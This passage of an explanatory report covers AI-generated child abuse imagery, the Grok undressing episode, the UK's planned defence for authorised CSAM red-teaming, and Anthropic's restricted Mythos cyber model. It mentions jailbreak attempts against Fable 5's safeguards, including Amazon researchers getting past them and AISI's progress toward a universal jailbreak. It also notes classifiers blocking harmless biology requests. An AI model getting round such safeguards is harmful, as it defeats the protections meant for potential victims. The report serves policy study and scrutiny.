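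OpenAI removes child sexual abuse material from its training data and trains its models to refuse requests for it. It checks uploaded files against the fingerprints of known abuse images, a method called hash matching. This can't recognise new images, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn to look for unknown material, along with classifiers that examine requests in context. Trained staff review a conversation only after a classifier flags it. OpenAI bans users who upload or request abuse material and reports them to NCMEC. It still sees people seeking sexual stories about children, as some AI Dungeon players did, and acknowledges that its systems are not foolproof. US law also prevents it from testing its models with real or simulated abuse material, a problem that Britain's new testing defence addresses.

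OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists 15,079 for the same period. The companies have different numbers of users and different detection systems, so the difference does not show that abuse is more common on OpenAI's services. OpenAI may also file several reports about one person or one file.

Anthropic says hash matching produced 12,614 of its reports, or 84%, so most of them concern known material that users uploaded rather than anything its models created. A classifier for new material produced another 2,018. Anthropic would have had no automatic way to find those a year earlier, when it described only hash matching. It also banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2026. Some of these bans were wrong, as some had been at AI Dungeon. Users appealed 398,000 of them, and Anthropic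 reversed 42,000, about one appeal in nine.

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, but its *Generative AI (GAI)* page shows that only a small share of the 2025 reports concerned people creating images.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports of suspected abuse material, mostly from scanning training data | 1.1 million |
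| Material that companies identified in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a written request | More than 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, with no written request in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
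| AI involved, but too little information to say how | More than 133,000 |

Amazon's reports contained nothing that police could act on. Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of them in the first half of 2025, which helps explain the figure of more than 440,000 that Kale and colleagues cited for that period. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn points out that companies mean different things when they tick the form's "Generative AI" box.

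To be useful, a report must also help someone find the offender or the child. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names twelve companies that left so much information out of more than half of their reports that NCMEC could not tell where the offence took place. One of them was xAI, although NCMEC saw significant improvement early in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Charles Grassley wrote to technology companies in April to complain about poor reports.

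### How Grok's image editing spread

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone could reply to another person's post, ask Grok to alter the photograph in it, and receive the result as a public reply. In late December 2025 X added one-click image editing, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | X introduces one-click editing with Grok |
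| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature surges |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asks X for an explanation |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image generation there to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that it will stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing |

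Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for *The New York Times*, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it. The paywall greatly reduced the number of images by limiting who could use the tool, but paying users could still make sexual images for almost another week.

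The research organisation AI Forensics found that about half the images it had collected up to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Within two weeks of the surge, X had changed what its users could do.

X's limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where AI Forensics found that the model would produce much more explicit images than on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok's image tool that appeared to show minors, and it passed them to French regulators. xAI also hosted these services, so it could restrict them without anyone else's cooperation. Most of the images AI Forensics had identified on X were still online on 2 January, although Grok's account had publicly acknowledged the abuse.

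Hosting also did not ensure that adequate limits were in place at launch. The danger was well known, since OpenAI had built safeguards against it into DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

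### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output on X was sexual. Their estimates differ partly because they studied different days and counted different things.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
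| What it counted | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Children | 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing | 101 sexualised images | No separate count |

In *Grok Unleashed*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to estimate each person's age, sex and how much they were wearing. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked those images by hand and found the 30 in the table, some of which showed very young children. The collection was not exhaustive, and Bouchaud did not extend the results to all of Grok's output.

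The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, did make that extension. It drew its 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million and used automated tools, with people checking the images that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, including the 101 of children. The estimate for children comes from scaling up the sample:

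101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, the usual 95% range for a random sample is about 19,000 to 28,000 images, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. Mistakes in judging age or sexual content could move the figure further. Vergnolle overstates CCDH's finding by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's definition included swimwear, so some of the images may not have been illegal.

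CCDH's rate for children was 0.5% of images, about three times AI Forensics' rate of 0.15%. The two results do not contradict each other, because AI Forensics collected most of its images before the surge began and counted only girls and young women in minimal clothing. Even at the lower rate, 4.4 million images would include more than 6,000 such images.

### What outsiders could see

Outsiders could discover all of this without Grok's weights because Grok posted its images publicly. *The New York Times* got its totals from an analytics company that collects posts on X. This kind of scrutiny still depends partly on what the platform allows. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into nonconsensual sexual images. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the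 Grok estimates came out.

The counts also leave out everything people made in private on Grok's app and website. Outsiders could test what those services would produce, as AI Forensics did, but only xAI could measure how often people used them to make sexual content. Outsiders had similarly limited evidence of how people used AI Dungeon: published stories, players' complaints, data exposed by a security flaw, and what OpenAI chose to disclose. If Grok had returned every edited image privately, the public would probably have had to rely on xAI's own monitoring, and xAI's reports to NCMEC in 2025 often contained too little information to act on.

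### The gap in Britain's law

The same distinction between public and private images shaped Ofcom's case. When it opened the investigation, Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service, tried to prevent people in the UK from seeing them, and removed them quickly. The Online Safety Act places these duties on X because its users share content with each other.

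The Act has much less to say about a chatbot that a person uses alone. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it does not regulate a chatbot at all if the service meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- the chatbot does not search several websites or databases for its answers
- it cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot that can generate pornography must check users' ages, but that rule keeps children from seeing the images and doesn't protect the people depicted in them. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although AI Forensics had found the most explicit images there. Possessing sexual images of children was already a crime in the UK, whether or not AI had made them, and from 6 February it also became illegal to create an intimate image of someone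 of any age without their consent. Those laws apply to the person who makes or keeps the image, so they did not fill the gap in the company's duty to prevent its creation.

The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation on the day of Ofcom's statement. It is examining whether X and xAI handled personal data lawfully and built in enough protection against harmful images, so its investigation may cover part of what Ofcom's could not.

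Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that X sometimes showed pornography to accounts that had not passed an age check, but this fault was unconnected with the Grok reports and X had corrected it. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no finding about the Grok images. It can fine X up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned all platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

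### Action elsewhere

Some governments acted faster by blocking the service. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, while India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology. Blocking protects people only while they are in the country, and it takes the chatbot away from everyone there.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, as Common Sense Media (2026) noted in a risk assessment of Grok. xAI also faces lawsuits. Vergnolle cites accusations that the company trained Grok on child abuse material and a complaint that it failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

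The European Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was part of X's service or closely enough connected to it, and wants the Commission to say so clearly. Otherwise a platform could avoid scrutiny of its riskiest feature by leaving it out of the report.

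The EU has also amended its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers general-purpose systems if such images are foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a company may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent these images. The duty therefore begins at launch, when Grok's safeguards fell short. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the ones they have. As of 3 December, the Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation of X, which it had opened more than ten months earlier.

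## The UK testing defence: examining a model when the test itself is a crime

The EU now requires companies to take reasonable measures against AI CSAM before they put a system on the market. A developer would normally check such measures by red teaming the model and counting how often it produced the forbidden output. With AI CSAM, producing that output is a crime. British law covers synthetic images as well as real ones, and a developer has no general right to make one to test a safeguard. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

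Outsiders have the same problem when they want to check a developer's claims. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write malware can show the result to others, but it is illegal to make, keep or share abuse material, even as evidence that an image model can produce it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the UK government authorise selected people to run these tests.

### Testing without making the images

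Without such permission, developers can check, in separate requests, whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children in ordinary scenes. If it can do both, they should assume it can combine them into an abuse image, as David Thiel warned about Stable Diffusion. Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses for a similar purpose.

Such tests provide some evidence about a model's abilities but much less about its safeguards. A classifier that blocks requests for abuse material will not block a request for a child with glasses, so the test cannot show whether the classifier works. It also cannot show how often the model would produce an illegal image. An authorised tester can estimate that rate by making direct requests. If 3,000 requests produce no illegal images, the failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.1% (the usual 95%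 limit is about three divided by the number of attempts). A service that received 100,000 similar requests might still produce up to 100 illegal images, but its developer would know roughly how large the problem could be.

Direct testing produces more illegal material the more often a model fails. In 1,000 requests, a model that fails 1% of the time produces about 10 illegal images, and one that fails 30% of the time produces about 300. A tester could stop at the first failure, but would then know the failure rate only roughly. The method that Suriyakumar and colleagues developed for add-on files avoids this problem, but it does not test whether a general-purpose model's safeguards work.

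### The image-generator offence

The Act also makes some models illegal. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a file of model weights, an add-on or a website. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

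The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. Stable Diffusion can produce abuse material but was not made for that purpose, whereas an add-on trained on pictures of a known victim was. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the child abuse measures, says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. It cites a web page that linked to models imitating 128 named victims. Images made with these models were already illegal, but the models were not.

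People have a defence if they received such a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people working to prevent or investigate crime also have defences. A hosting site does not commit the offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and acts promptly once it finds out.

These defences apply only to the generator offence, so an investigator might lawfully hold an abusive model and still face a separate charge for the images it produced during a test.

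### How the testing defence would work

Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create defences for people authorised to test technology. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or whether a tool could be used to produce it. The first purpose would suit an add-on found on a criminal forum, and the second a general-purpose model before or after release.

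Under the Act, the Secretary of State chooses the testers. The UK government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The government can set and change conditions for each tester, and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It can also charge fees to recover its costs and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

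Section 112 lists the offences for which the government may provide a defence. The main ones for England and Wales are:

| What a tester might do | Where the offence comes from |
|---|---|
| Create, share or keep an indecent photograph of a child, or a realistic imitation of one | Protection of Children Act 1978 and Criminal Justice Act 1988 |
| Keep other prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Coroners and Justice Act 2009 |
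| Make or keep a model adapted for child abuse images | The new image-generator offence |
| Keep written advice on sexually abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015 |
| Create a fake intimate image of an adult | Sexual Offences Act 2003 |
| Keep extreme pornography | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 |

The fourth row adds language models. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government had widened an earlier proposal to also cover advice on grooming techniques. An authorised tester could therefore check whether a chatbot gives such advice, as well as what an image model produces.

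### What is in force

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* overview. Its parts take effect at different times, and the testing defence needs further regulations before anyone can use it.

| Part of the Act | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 72 to 74 | Ban child abuse image generators | Not in force in August 2026; no starting date |
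| Sections 111 and 112 | Let the government create the testing defence | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Regulations under section 111 | Would create the defence itself | Apparently none so far |
| Section 248 | Lets the government extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services | In force since 29 April 2026 |

A developer that generated abuse images as a test in early December 2026 would therefore have had no protection from the *Crime and Policing Act*. The Act requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the regulations that bring in the defence. The government must also consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.

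The offence has also been slow to take effect. In 2025 the Home Office said the UK would be the first country to ban AI tools designed to create child abuse images, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Parliament has approved the ban, but prosecutors still could not use it in August 2026.

Once the ban takes effect, anyone who holds an abusive add-on to study it will need a defence. Some will be able to argue that they are helping to prevent crime, but they would have to prove it in court. If the ban starts before the testing regulations, cautious researchers may stop examining files that they could previously hold lawfully.

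### The government's reasons

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that the old law blocked companies from testing for AI CSAM, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Developers could not find out when safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked. The bill already allowed some testing of image generators, but the government replaced that provision with a broader one that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

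The announcement relied on IWF figures for January to October. Reports of AI material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, and images of children aged two or under rose from 5 to 92. But the total number of AI images and videos fell by about 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560. The case for testing did not depend on the headline claim that reports had doubled, because developers could not check their safeguards whether the totals rose or fell.

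The memorandum gives three reasons for leaving so much to regulations and individual authorisations: the conditions will probably be technical, AI changes quickly, and a delay in approving a new tester could leave nobody able to examine a new kind of model. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation, which the government describes as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Peers and MPs may therefore not know which companies will use the rules when they vote on them.

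### Handling the images and protecting staff

A well-meant test can still harm people. If a model reproduces a known victim's likeness, testing it directly may create a new abuse image of that person. The image could leak, and staff who check the results may have to look at it. The government said it would bring together experts on AI and child safety to work out how to protect the data, prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing.

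Automatic classifiers could sort the output so that people see less of it, but they make mistakes, particularly in judging age, so someone would probably have to check at least a sample. The conditions could require testers to stop after a set number of failures, delete images quickly and use an isolated computer. Quick deletion would make it harder to verify the result later, so testers might keep a record of the model version, the number of requests and how they classified each response.

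Someone could also use an authorisation as cover for making or keeping abuse material. According to the memorandum, the government wanted the power to create a new offence because a tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. That offence could carry only a fine. The regulations will determine whether a tester who broke the conditions would also lose the defence, and so face the much heavier penalties for the underlying crimes.

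### Permission to test and a duty to test

The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, welcomed the plan, saying it "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release and that developers must design safety into new technology. Sections 111 and 112 permit authorised tests, but no developer has to apply for authorisation, and one that does test can release the model whatever the result. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, supported the reform but said testing should be mandatory.

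The record of open video models supports her. Only one of the ten developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported testing for sexual content, although the others could legally have tested with adult content. A voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already take the problem seriously, and offenders can use models from other companies.

Mandatory testing before release would also have limits. Many developers are outside Britain, and individuals publish thousands of modified models, too many for a small group of authorised testers to examine. Testers of a new open-weight model would need to examine fine-tuned versions as well. A rule also could not recall weights that people already have.

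Another route may lead Britain to something close to a duty to test. Section 248 lets the government extend the Online Safety Act to AI services that produce illegal content, including standalone chatbots of the kind Ofcom could not investigate in the Grok case. A consultation on using this power opened on 8 December 2026 and runs until 26 January 2027 (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals would require providers to assess how likely their services are to generate illegal material and to reduce that risk. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

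A company can hardly assess that risk well if it is not allowed to test for it, so the new duties would make the testing defence more useful. But they appear to exclude developers that only publish model weights for others to run, because Section 248 applies to internet services capable of generating content.

### Liability in Germany

German law has no special offence for image generators in general, but a developer could still be guilty of helping a user commit a crime. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when that might happen. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed a case in which someone downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to make realistic abuse images. They also considered how the answer would change if, for example, the developer hosted the model or had weaker safeguards.

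The user commits the main offence. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting it, but only if they acted intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk of abuse. Good safeguards make intent hard to prove, while poor ones can suggest that the developer accepted the risk. A ban on abuse images in the terms of use can suggest the same, because it shows that the developer foresaw the misuse.

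Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the safeguards must be state of the art when the user gets access to the model. For open weights, that means the day of the download. A developer that published a well-protected model in 2024 could therefore be at risk if someone downloads the same file in 2026, after better safeguards have become available.

The study recommends red teaming as a safeguard. By its own reasoning, however, a test that the model fails could help prosecutors show that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway. Skipping tests would not be safe either, because experienced developers can hardly claim that they never expected misuse. The study's scenarios concern users who want abuse images, so they do not settle whether an employee who requests such images to check a filter commits the main offence.

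No court has tested this legal interpretation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. They point to the earlier case of CompuServe, an internet provider whose German manager received a suspended two-year sentence in 1998 because customers had used the service to reach abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but no law clarified providers' position until 2007.

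Britain, unlike Germany, can prosecute companies as well as individuals. Since 29 June 2026, a company has generally been criminally liable for an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. A British developer therefore has its own reason to get authorisation before its managers approve a test.

### Liability in the United States

American law is less settled on synthetic images, but it gives testers little protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children in sexual situations, partly because they could be made without abusing a child. Federal law still prohibits obscene images and images altered to show an identifiable child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the American approach with that of Britain,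 whose ban includes AI images.

A red team cannot safely rely on the narrower American rules, because it does not know in advance whether a model will reproduce a real child's face, and courts decide case by case what is obscene. Under federal law, a person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That might protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a team that deliberately makes hundreds of requests. OpenAI says US law rules out such tests.

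The British defence will apply only to offences under UK law. An American developer could ask an authorised body in Britain to run the tests, but the authorisation would not protect the developer's staff in California. Sending them images from the tests could create a new legal problem, so the British testers might have to report only counts and descriptions.

### What the public could learn from the tests

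If the regulations work as planned, an organisation such as the IWF could provide much better evidence than testers now get from harmless substitutes. It could also examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which section 111 does not require. Hosted models would be harder to test, because requests for abuse material can lead to a ban and a report to NCMEC. A tester would therefore need an arrangement with the company first.

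This would still fall short of public scrutiny. The government would choose the testers and could set conditions on their work. The Act does not require anyone to publish the results or name the authorised organisations. The government may also authorise developers to test their own models. If a developer announces that its model passed, outsiders will have no lawful way to repeat the test.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing the requests that worked would help offenders. The Act also extends the ban on paedophile manuals to advice on making abuse images, although that change was not in force in August either. But testers could safely publish the model version, the number of requests, the failure rate and whether they had fine-tuned the model. A second authorised organisation could repeat important tests without making the images public. Parliament could require both steps when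 it votes on the regulations, but it will have no vote on the conditions in each authorisation.

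## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a model limited to vetted users

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at breaking into computers. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company said it did not plan a public release and gave about 50 organisations access for cybersecurity work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic chose the users itself, whereas under Britain's planned testing defence the government would choose who may run tests that are otherwise illegal.

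### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, its first such review. Testing then showed a large jump in cybersecurity skills. Without human guidance, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it also wrote an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system or take it over.

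In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of known crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and five attempts per group to build an exploit. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at similar work. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and could use four different ones to take control, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, and the browser's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed the flaws, so the result does not show that the model could take over an up-to-date browser.

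Outside testers had the model attack a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It was the first leading model to succeed. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended networks by itself.

Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of these skills. In a footnote to the system card, it wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the most serious risks, did not require this. Its assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic judged catastrophic risks in these areas to be low and assessed cybersecurity separately.

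The partners got a model with few restrictions. Anthropic used classifiers to watch for requests that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; requests that are sometimes innocent but very dangerous, such as writing exploits; and requests that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of them, because defenders need to do much of this work. Instead, Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse afterwards. As with LLaMA, each additional partner added to the risk, but Anthropic could still close an account.

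### The case for a head start

Anyone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. A request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, as OpenAI noted when it set up a similar programme in February. A developer therefore cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to defend it.

Limiting access can let defenders use the model first. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models and might not release them safely. If the organisations responsible for widely used software searched it with Mythos Preview before then, they could repair many flaws before attackers found them. The model had already found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another in the video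 software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic offered the project's partners and other participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then have to write a repair, called a patch, and users have to install it. A head start protects people only if most of this happens before attackers get a comparable model.

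### How quickly defenders repaired the flaws

Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

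It published fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw and rated it this severe | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked the flaw | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed both the flaw and its severity | 1,094 |
| Maintainers received a report | About 530 |
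| Maintainers patched the flaw | 75 |

The rows do not quite form a sequence, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. About 62% of the checked flaws were as serious as the model had estimated, which suggests that about 3,900 of the 6,202 were. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of those 3,900 or so.

The figures were early, since researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw and many of these deadlines had not passed. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers had not announced. But it acknowledged that the low number of patches reflected a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

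Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. The head start therefore helped organisations with their own security staff most and volunteers least, although companies also depend on the volunteers' software. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

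### How quickly rivals caught up

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, rather than from training specifically for security work. Every leading developer is trying to improve those abilities, so others were likely to develop similar security skills without aiming to.

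The weights of GLM-5.3, which could build complete cyberattacks, went online less than five months after the Mythos announcement. The model may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview, since Barry's estimated lag would place it closer to the hosted models of early 2026. For flaws found in April and reported promptly, a five-month lead is longer than the usual 90-day disclosure period. It is much too short if thousands of flaws still need a person to check them.

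OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, seven months after Mythos Preview. According to the company's own figures, collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe. Some may have been in code written since the spring, but the result suggests that months of searching with Mythos Preview had not found all of Firefox's serious flaws. A head start for defenders can reduce the number of flaws left for attackers to find without eliminating them.

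There is less evidence on whether other models could have found the same flaws as Mythos. The Firefox figures suggest that Opus 4.6 could find some of them, but far fewer. In June, Anthropic tested other models on a different set of flaws, which Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, to identify despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several of these models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, to show that its safeguards had not let through anything unusual, after the Amazon researchers' findings had led the US government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The comparison shows that weaker models can find some real flaws, but it does not cover the harder ones that Anthropic had cited in April as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

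### Fable for the public, Mythos for approved users

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Anthropic said that day that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

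A week later Anthropic released such a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic said months of work had now made the safeguards robust enough, and that it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. This work may explain the change, but outsiders had little time to examine the safeguards between the two statements.

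Classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). If so, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic expected this to annoy users less than a refusal. The company also began keeping all conversations with both models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

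Before launch, outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of forbidden tasks, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic acknowledged that preventing them completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch the people using them. Some security experts warned that the safeguards might not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

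### How often Fable blocks harmless requests

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. At launch, the classifiers sent a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average across all Fable users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted every one, biologists could hardly use the model for their work, yet the overall figure could still be below 5%.

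Biologists were among the worst affected. For a time, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic later wrote that it had expected many mistaken blocks. It accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. At the end of June, it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company said the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say how much more.

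Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which one model is offered to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and by application as Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this small gap to Fable's safeguards, though the test covers science in general rather than the sensitive parts of biology.

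Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page comparing the company's models, also shows how quickly cybersecurity skills spread beyond the restricted models. On a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% without its safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. In April Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but by the autumn it relied on classifiers to stop the public from using similar skills.

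### Anthropic's three levels of access

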